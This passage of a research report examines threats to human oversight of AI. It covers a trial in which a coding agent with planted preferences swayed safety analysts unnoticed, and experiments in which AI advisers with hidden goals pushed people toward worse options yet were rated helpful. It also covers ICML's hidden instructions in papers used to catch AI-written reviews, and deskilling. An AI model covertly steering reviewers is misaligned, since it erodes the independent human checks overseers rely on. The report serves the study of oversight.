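It isn't clear how much experience would help. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 people, though, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) gives a more favourable picture of experts. In that study, 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test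 with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Such scrutiny finds mistakes, so it may do little in a choice between two valid options.

Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Blind graders found serious flaws in the method or code of 6 of their 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 65. The difference in flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, but the analysts weren't assigned at random, and people who turn down an agent may differ in skill or in how they work. Even so, the comparison fits other evidence that assistance can make work more accurate. Avoiding the agent altogether could make judgment calls more independent but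 leave more analyses with serious flaws.

### Why asking reviewers isn't enough

Asking reviewers whether the agent influenced them may not reveal its influence. After the task, Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without letting them look back at their conversation with the agent. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

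The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything, since the question asked for reasons, and someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give the argument rather than its source. An analyst could also have known a standard argument already, so the 77% doesn't prove that the agent supplied every reason. The evidence of influence comes from the coin flips, and little of that influence is visible in the analysts' written justifications.

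More direct questions didn't reveal the agent's influence either. When asked, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They had some basis for this, since they had chosen the recommendation themselves and the agent's direct effect on it was uncertain, but they may not have realised how much the earlier choices had determined it. Analysts who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, against 73 for those who departed from it at least once, so a developer couldn't have used confidence to identify the analysts who deferred.

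People also misreport this kind of influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The prices affected estate agents' valuations as strongly as students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

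Asking whether an assistant was helpful has the same weakness. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, and some of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these misaligned advisers raised the odds of people preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people called one type of misaligned adviser helpful and 79% called the other type helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The misaligned advisers' ratings were somewhat lower, but a developer who saw that four in five users were satisfied would have no reason to suspect a problem.

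A question such as "Did AI affect your judgment?" can still record that someone used an agent, but it can't measure how much the agent changed their choices. Turner draws the same conclusion from the trial.

### Several reviewers, one assistant

Organisations often ask several people to review an important decision because their separate mistakes and preferences should partly cancel out. This works less well if the reviewers all consult the same assistant.

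Suppose several reviewers each estimate how often a model cheats, and the developer averages their estimates. Let σ² be the variance of each estimate, and r the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average of n estimates is then:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

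effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent reviewers is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

| Correlation between reviewers | 5 reviewers count as | 20 reviewers count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
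| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.6 is only an illustration, but the Anthropic trial allows a rough estimate for judgment calls. In the trial, separate coin flips set the preferences of each analyst's agent, so those preferences weren't linked. Suppose one coin flip instead set the agent's preference for a panel of five, and each person followed it 86% of the time and had no other reason to agree. Each person's choice would then have a correlation of 0.72 with the agent's preference, and any two people's choices would have a correlation of 0.72 squared, or about 0.52. The five would count as about 1.6 independent reviewers.

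A single reviewer would side with the agent 86% of the time, but a majority of the five-person panel would do so 98% of the time. Taking a vote therefore strengthens the agent's influence, because the others usually outvote the occasional reviewer who disagrees. The panel's decision would also look much more convincing, since all five would choose the agent's option 47% of the time, whereas five people choosing separately between two equally popular options would be unanimous only 6% of the time.

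Reviewers who use the same model may well face a shared preference like this, even if nobody planted it. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Such an agent might argue less forcefully, so people might follow it less often than they did in the trial, but its preferences would be the same for everyone. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams relying on one model could produce a false consensus and weaken the independence of AI safety review.

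Some fields already rely heavily on a few agents, so colleagues at different universities could end up taking advice from the same model. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 social scientists, of whom 20% used coding agents regularly. Among those users, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used OpenAI's Codex, the next most common. The survey recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude, so the figures may not represent the whole field.

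Running one agent many times doesn't replace a panel of people either. Nesta, a British innovation charity, examined repeated runs of an AI analyst and found that its choice of statistical model depended on the programming language. In R, it reported effects for individuals on every run, while in Python it reported effects for the population, apparently because different software libraries are popular in each language. Two reviewers could therefore disagree only because one works in R and the other in Python, so their disagreement doesn't prove that they thought independently. In another reanalysis, the agent's modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's human analysts had concluded that the data violated core assumptions behind that method, but the agent didn't reach that conclusion in any run.

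Sharing an assistant can lead reviewers to count sabotage the same way, which makes it easier for a developer to compare one model with the next. But the developer could get that consistency by writing the counting rule down and having people debate it once, instead of treating five reviewers' use of the agent's preferred rule as five opinions in its favour.

### Proposed remedies

The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. They also recommend showing decision points during the work and having people state their assumptions. The trial tested none of these ideas, since every agent argued for one side.

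The closest evidence on asking people for their view before the agent replies is discouraging. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they still gave way 60% of the time. In the heart-sound trial, physicians also often abandoned a correct verdict they had already recorded. Asking first would at least record what the person thought before the agent replied. It would also make people form a view on the many decisions where they would otherwise have none, which could matter more than protecting views they already hold.

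Having an agent argue both sides has a little more support, although the evidence comes from questions with right answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, fact-checkers who saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but didn't become clearly more accurate. Accuracy isn't at issue when both options are defensible, so this approach may suit judgment calls better than fact-checking. An agent could still make a stronger case for the option it is biased toward, and a reader who sees both arguments might assume the comparison was fair.

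Turner suggests giving a coding agent standing instructions to list the choices it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent makes this fairly easy, since four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses, and the agent can run them all. If 15 of the 16 put a model's sabotage rate below the limit, it matters little who made the choices. If only eight do, the people approving the model know that the result depends on judgment, and they can debate the choices directly. This doesn't help with options that neither the agent nor the analyst thought of.

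Organisations could also choose in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them, as the researchers recommend. In a safety review, these might include what counts as a failure and what limit a model has to meet. People could settle both before an agent opens the results.

Developers can test any of these remedies with the method that revealed the problem. They would again assign the agent's preference at random, and would also randomly assign reviewers to either the ordinary agent or one that asks for their view first. If the flip rate fell from 72 points to 20, the remedy would have worked, even if people disagreed about which option was right. Developers would run the test on practice cases or completed reviews, because planting random preferences in a live safety review would let chance influence whether a real model goes ahead.

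## Undisclosed AI use in reviews meant to be unassisted

A developer that wants some reviews done without AI can tell reviewers not to use it, but then has to find out whether they complied. Undisclosed use distorts any measurement based on those reviews. Suppose unassisted reviewers correct 40% of a model's mistakes, but a fifth of the group meant to work unassisted secretly copies that model's answers. The group's measured correction rate will be 32%, and the developer will underestimate how many mistakes people can catch without AI.

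### Crowdworkers since 2023

Much of the evidence concerns crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of AI use among them in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. In July 2023 they asked workers on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, to summarise medical abstracts, and gave no instructions about AI. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and on AI-written ones, they estimated that about a third of the workers had used AI.

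In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging AI use. The table shows the classifier's estimate for each group.

| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

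Directly asking workers not to use AI and adding an obstacle to using it cut AI use by nearly half, but about one worker in six still used it. Many users also denied it. Only 11 of the 31 workers whose submissions showed especially clear signs of AI use admitted it. Disabling copy-paste, one of the obstacles, also removes one of the best clues to who used AI.

More recent figures vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied and pasted in a suspicious pattern or who said they had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were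 working together. The higher figure probably reflects that platform's wider problems as well as people's willingness to use AI.

When Xu and Malkin asked a separate Prolific group not to use AI, the share they flagged for using it fell from 8% to zero, but that difference is only four people and could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy-paste instead. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, so the restriction didn't make people do the work carefully.

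A plain request for people's own answers may also lead AI agents to refuse. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three AI agents that can fill in web forms. When the survey included such a request, Claude's and Gemini's agents each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's completed the survey in 7 of 30.

Researchers who collect such data know about the problem but are often unsure what to do. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related fields. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. The true number is probably higher, because researchers can't report AI use they didn't detect, and those with more than five years' experience noticed it more often (60%).

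The 44 relied most on AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion; 28 mentioned each. Speed looks like a poor guide. Workers who admitted using AI in the 2023 experiment took 22% less time than the others, according to the published version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the rest (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six), although that difference could be due to chance.

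### Expert reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Many crowdworkers earn a fixed amount per task, which gives them a reason to hurry. A developer's reviewers may care more about the result and have more to lose. The closest large test of reviewers like these took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers and those who broke a rule could have their own submissions rejected.

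ICML had two rules on the use of large language models in reviewing. One banned them at every stage, except for inadvertent use through ordinary tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The organisers chose this design because past reviewers were divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a small survey in which about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to have AI available.

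The organisers reported the violations in March 2026. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), everyone under the ban had chosen it or said that either rule was fine. Even so, the organisers found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 of these people. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer designated for each paper had broken the rule. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews showed AI use.

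To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's file for an AI to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. A person checked every review that contained them. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which introduced the method, reported no false flags in tests of a version with similarly strict error control. But the organisers acknowledged that the check may catch only some of the most careless AI use.

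*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) estimated AI use under the same ban in two other ways.

| Method | Result under the ban | What it can miss or overcount |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews | Misses most uses other than copying an AI's output |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of 732 reviewers admitted use | Misses people who deny it or don't respond |
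| Text classifier | About 48% of sampled reviews not rated human-written | Can count human reviews that AI only polished, and makes mistakes |

The true rate of AI use is probably well above 1.5%, but by how much is unclear. Only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, which excluded those the organisers had already caught. The two higher figures also include people who formed their own verdict and then asked an AI to polish the English, so their judgment was unassisted. Polishing was the most common use among reviewers who used AI under either rule (74%), but 67% used it to understand the paper, which does make a review assisted.

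Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. The more permissive rule was no easier to follow, and 36.5% of reviewers under it reported at least one use it explicitly banned. About 15% had asked an AI to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which is close to asking it to judge the paper.

Among reviewers who would accept either rule, ICML randomly assigned some to the ban on AI or the permissive rule. The classifier rated 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 35% under the permissive rule. A rule against AI therefore reduces its use, but a developer can't assume that everyone who accepts the rule works unassisted.

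### Did the ban change the verdicts?

Among papers whose authors allowed AI use, ICML also picked some at random and switched them to the ban. The switched papers received an average score of 3.31 out of 6, compared with 3.32 for the others. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others.

This near-zero difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers used AI in both groups. The classifier rated 59% of reviews of the switched papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the other papers, so the ban changed AI use in only about 22% of reviews. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.2 points, the two groups' averages would differ by only about 0.04, which the reported statistics don't rule out. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews and found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient. But that study was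 observational, and lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

Average scores also can't show whether reviewers' mistakes became more like an AI's. Measuring that would require papers with known flaws, which the trial didn't have.

### Estimating use is easier than proving it

Detectors that judge only the text make many mistakes. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four language models to identify AI-written answers in surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models wrongly flagged between 6% and 42% of answers on average. Those models are now old, but newer detectors must handle newer AI writing and text that people and AI wrote together.

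Even a fairly good detector can lead to many false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviewers used AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 6% of those who didn't. It will flag 80 reviewers who used AI and 54 who didn't, so about 40% of the accusations will be wrong.

The same detector can still give a good estimate for the whole group:

share using AI = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

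In this example, the correction gives (13.4% − 6%) / (80% − 6%), or 10%, which is the true rate. Veselovsky and colleagues used this kind of correction for one of their estimates. It works only if the developer knows the detector's error rates for the type of text under review, and those rates can change when people start using a new model.

A developer can therefore use weak evidence to decide how much to trust a set of reviews, but needs much stronger evidence before punishing anyone. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected workers' submissions and 7 withheld payment, though they often relied on subjective signs. ICML's check made false accusations very unlikely but probably missed most of the AI use.

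### When the review is only a label

All these prevalence figures are for written answers. Alignment reviewers often give only a label or a score, such as "answer A is better" or "4 out of 5", and one copied from an AI assistant looks the same as the reviewer's own.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test for this case. It belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which score people by comparing their answers with other people's instead of with an answer key. Ordinary versions can fail when many people copy an AI, because the copiers agree with one another. The new method asks whether a reviewer's answers still carry information about other reviewers' answers once the AI's label is known. It works in four steps:

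1. The developer has an AI label the same items and groups the items by its label.
2. Within each group, the developer measures how often a reviewer and a colleague give the same answer to the same item.
3. The developer then compares the reviewer's answer to one item with the colleague's answer to a different item in that group. This shows how often they would agree just because both usually give a certain answer.
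4. The developer subtracts the second rate from the first and averages the results across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

The score for one group is therefore:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

Suppose an AI has labelled 100 transcripts "no violation", and a careful colleague finds violations in 20 of them. The table compares four other reviewers with this colleague.

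| Reviewer | Violations marked | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 20, including 16 that the colleague marked | 92% | 68% | 0.24 |
| Gives way to the AI in half of disagreements | 10, including 8 that the colleague marked | 86% | 74% | 0.12 |
| Copies the AI | None | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Guesses | 20 at random | 68% | 68% | 0 |

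The honest reviewer and the colleague agree on 16 violations and 76 clean transcripts, or 92% of items. If they answered about unrelated transcripts, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. The extra 24 points come from both having noticed things in the transcripts that the AI missed. The copier agrees with the colleague 80% of the time because the copier always answers "no violation" and the colleague gives that answer for 80% of transcripts. Their agreement would still be 80% if the colleague's answers were about unrelated transcripts.

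For scores with more than two values, the method counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than they would by chance.

The score measures what a reviewer adds to the AI's label, so it is more useful for judging a dataset than for accusing a person of copying. A reviewer who copied the AI's labels would score zero, but so would one who guessed. An honest reviewer would also score zero if the AI were right about every item and all the careful reviewers agreed with it.

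### What the method assumes

The method needs several people to label the same items, and it assumes that the items are broadly alike and that the reviewers are too. It also assumes that the developer wants careful human judgment as the standard. If the AI were much better than people, the method could reward mistakes that people share.

The most important assumption is that, among items with the same AI label, two honest reviewers' answers are more closely related than an answer copied from an AI is to an honest one, or than two copied answers are to each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five older models on toxicity labels and on people's preferences between AI answers. The assumption generally held when the developer's labels and the copied labels came from the same model.

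A stricter condition, under which copied labels carry almost no further information, generally did not hold. A copier's score is zero in the table but won't always be, because two runs of the same model can give different but related labels.

Under the weaker assumption, honest reviewers still have a higher expected score than people who copy or guess on some or all items. The people who copy include those who defer to the AI equally often in every kind of disagreement, because their answers look like those of someone who copies a random share of the items. This guarantee does not cover people who defer more in some cases than in others, as the Greek teachers did with an AI's harsh marks. The method may therefore miss some of an assistant's influence on people who also do the work themselves.

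To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some real labellers in existing datasets with simulated cheats. On the preference data, which most resembles the labels developers use in training, the method scored a real labeller above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. With less favourable mixtures of cheats, the new method's rate fell to 77%, and the others did worse than chance.

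That isn't accurate enough to justify accusing anyone, since someone who cheated would score higher than a real labeller about one time in seven. Some of the "real" labellers may also have cheated. Simpler methods can work better when only a few people copy or when the copiers all use different models, because they are then easier to tell apart from everyone else. Unlike someone hiring anonymous crowdworkers, a developer probably knows which assistant its staff use. If it doesn't, it can calculate each score against several models and keep the lowest.

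### Monitoring and privacy

Closer monitoring can provide better evidence, but it intrudes on reviewers. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, mouse activity and internet addresses, and told participants so in advance. They recommend logging copying and pasting, but warn that collecting unnecessary data raises privacy concerns and treat compulsory screen recording as a last resort. Staff who review transcripts every day would have more reason to object than someone doing a five-minute survey, since an employer could also use the logs to judge their productivity.

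Peer prediction intrudes much less because it needs only the labels that reviewers already submit. Another option is to provide an assistant and record how people use it, as NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, planned to do in a 2026 experiment with reviewers who consent. The experiment logs all their questions and the AI's answers, and replaces names with random codes. Such logs can't show whether someone also used a different AI, which is one reason for a restricted review environment.

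The easiest way to learn about undisclosed AI use is to ask the reviewers, if they can answer safely. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and more than half had concealed their use. An anonymous survey can give a developer a rough idea of how common undisclosed use is among its own reviewers, but it can't identify the affected reviews. To identify them, Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe how they used AI, in a culture that doesn't stigmatise disclosure. If reviewers can say without being punished that they looked at an AI's answer, the developer can count those reviews as assisted and give the items to someone else.

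## Skills and habits that remain when the assistant is switched off

A reviewer who follows the rules and uses no assistant during a review may still have worked with one every day for months. That review counts as unassisted, but the earlier work may have changed the reviewer in three ways that are easy to confuse.

*Lost skill* means the reviewer has become worse at the task, for instance at tracing an agent's commands through a long log. *Adopted standards* means the reviewer now looks for what the assistant looks for. If the assistant always flagged deleted files and never commented on misleading wording, the reviewer may check for deletions and skim the prose. *Expectation* is the assumption that something else, such as an automated monitor, will catch whatever the reviewer misses.

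Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer errs on 20% of items whether or not the model is right. Both are wrong on 20 items. If lost skill or expectation raises the reviewer's error rate to 30% on all items, both are wrong on 30, but the joint-error ratio stays at 1. A reviewer who adopts the model's standards might still err on 20% of the items the model gets right, but on 70% of those the model gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 70 items and the ratio is 2.8, although the reviewer's overall error rate is only 25%.

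Lost skill could also raise the ratio if reviewers got worse mainly at hard cases where the model struggles too. But only adopting the model's standards directly leads reviewers to make the same mistakes as the model.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge made the argument about lost skill in 1983, before AI assistants existed, under the name "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline. The operator is then least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where a person must step in.

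Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." The agent now finds and weighs the evidence, work that once kept its supervisor in practice. The supervisor mostly approves what the agent proposes and gradually loses the knowledge needed to reject a bad proposal.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its supervisor has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't establish that supervisors get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues mostly cite users' own accounts and studies of other tasks, and they call for more research on how people's abilities change in practice.

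### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence from real work comes from four Polish clinics. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction.

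The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the drop. The patients differed between the two periods, and the clinics became much busier. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended a screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from the waiting list. The researchers also had no record of withdrawal time, which indicates how long a doctor spent inspecting the colon. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published criticisms and adds that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not clearly fall, which is hard to reconcile with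 a real loss of skill.

Another figure in the study suggests that something besides AI changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but a useful AI should have raised the rate if patients and working conditions had stayed the same.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Nearly half of the later examinations were unaided, so they were still getting plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI left doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked alone. They did not test whether the doctors now missed the same growths as the AI, so the study provides no evidence about shared errors.

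A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better at finding adenomas without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. This study was also observational, but three years gave any loss of skill more time to appear.

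### Learning a task with AI beside you

New reviewers may never acquire the skill at all. Anthropic tested this with 52 mostly junior software developers, who had to complete two coding tasks using an unfamiliar library. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other group worked by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. This is the skill closest to reviewing a model's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

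Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant, which the researchers worked out from screen recordings.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the result | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
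| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, more capable developers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. Still, the seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant, so people can use AI without learning less.

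*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of randomised experiments. In the second, 585 people worked through fraction problems with or without an AI, which the researchers then removed without warning. People who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Among those with AI access, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on a test at the start.

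The AI group had missed some practice but would not have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. Some of them may have been less willing to make an effort once the help was gone. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group, but the difference in the second experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance. A safety reviewer who gives up early on a tedious transcript could do as much damage as one who lacks the skill to read it.

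Some people have kept what they learned from AI after they stopped using it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In a study by Lira and colleagues, practising with AI improved people's later writing without it. In another study, a personalised AI dialogue corrected misconceptions about psychology better than a neutral one did, and people still benefited two months later.

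### How to tell lost skill from a missing tool

Reviewers will often do worse on the day a developer takes away their assistant, just as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that this drop alone doesn't show that the person has lost any ability. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a better comparison for people who check factual claims. Some people practise with AI and others practise without it, and after a delay everyone judges new claims unaided:

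transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with AI − later unaided accuracy after practice without AI

A negative result means that practising with AI prepared people less well than practising without it. Those who practised with AI could still have improved, so they lost skill only if their unaided accuracy fell between the start and a later, comparable test.

Measuring accuracy during assisted work can't replace testing reviewers without the assistant. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who used AI solved puzzles faster with it than they later did alone, while people who never asked for AI were faster in the final round than before. A developer that relied on assisted scores would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers work alone.

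### Repeating the AI's errors after it has gone

Standards adopted from the assistant are harder to notice, because a reviewer can be good at the task overall and still repeat one of the assistant's mistakes. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a randomised experiment with 86 medical students. Each student looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was more common.

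In the first phase, the students classified 60 images. Half the students saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI above each image, and the other half worked alone. The AI was right on 50 images and wrong on the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. In the second phase, everyone classified 25 new images without AI. Five of these were evenly split between dark and light, so they had no right answer. Nobody received feedback in either phase.

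| Images | Students who had the AI in the first phase | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, first phase: errors | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark, second phase: errors | 26% | 1% |
| Other images with a right answer, second phase: errors | 0% | 2% |
| Evenly split, second phase: answers that matched the AI's mistake | 76% | 39% |

The students kept making the AI's mistake after it was switched off, and extended it to evenly split images they had never seen the AI classify. On everything else, they made slightly fewer errors than students who had not worked with the AI. If the AI had repeated its mistake in the second phase, the students who had worked with it would have corrected 74% of its errors, compared with 99% for the others. Almost all their remaining errors were ones the AI would have made too, so their joint-error ratio would have been close to 4, the highest possible for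 this set of images, even though they reached every verdict unassisted.

The task was artificial, and the second phase followed soon after the first, so the experiment can't show whether such a habit lasts for months. But the mistake was easy to see, since students without AI almost never made it. An assistant's blind spot in alignment work would probably be subtler, and reviewers would be less likely to notice that they had picked it up.

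Knowing that the AI makes mistakes offers only partial protection. In the last of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), about 81% of participants noticed errors in the AI's advice, but many still followed it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that telling people an AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced the carry-over of AI bias more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who never used it.

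Evidence from outside the laboratory is less worrying. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of human forecasters and language models across different kinds of question. The biases were very similar before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the two should have stayed similar or become more so. The questions may have changed between the two periods, so this doesn't rule out carry-over. The early similarity also suggests that models had learned biases from people, in which case a reviewer could share a model's blind spot without having used the model.

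### Expecting another check

Expecting AI support can weaken a review even if the reviewer has lost no skill and adopted no habits from using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which people detected less when expecting AI support, but they describe such experiments as early-stage and in need of confirmation in real clinical work.

A reviewer who knows that an automated monitor will also read a transcript might stop at the first plausible explanation. The developer would then have two checks, but the human one would be weaker than its record from before the monitor was introduced would suggest. If the reviewer misses a failure this way and the monitor misses it too, nobody catches it. This problem depends on what reviewers believe about the rest of the process, so it could appear on the first day and disappear as soon as they learn that their verdict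 is final.

### What unassisted practice can restore

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task without it. The case for this is strongest when the concern is lost skill. Trattner cites airline cockpit research by Casner and colleagues, who found that flying skills deteriorated when pilots seldom practised them. Cognitive skills such as navigation and recalling procedures suffered most. By analogy, reviewers would need to practise deciding what to look for and how to investigate it, as well as reading transcripts. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that of the harms it considers, lost skill is in principle the most straightforward to treat, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced.

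In both colonoscopy studies, doctors continued to do about half of examinations without AI. Detection in these examinations held up for three years in one study and fell within months in the other. Neither study varied how much unaided work the doctors did, so we can't tell from them how much practice is enough, or whether practice explains the better result.

Practice alone may do little to stop people from adopting an AI's standards or keeping them afterwards. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment from 2023, people classified 40 images with a faulty AI and then 40 without it. Their error rate on the type of image the AI got wrong was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group classified 40 images without the AI first and got only 7% of that type wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once they used the AI.

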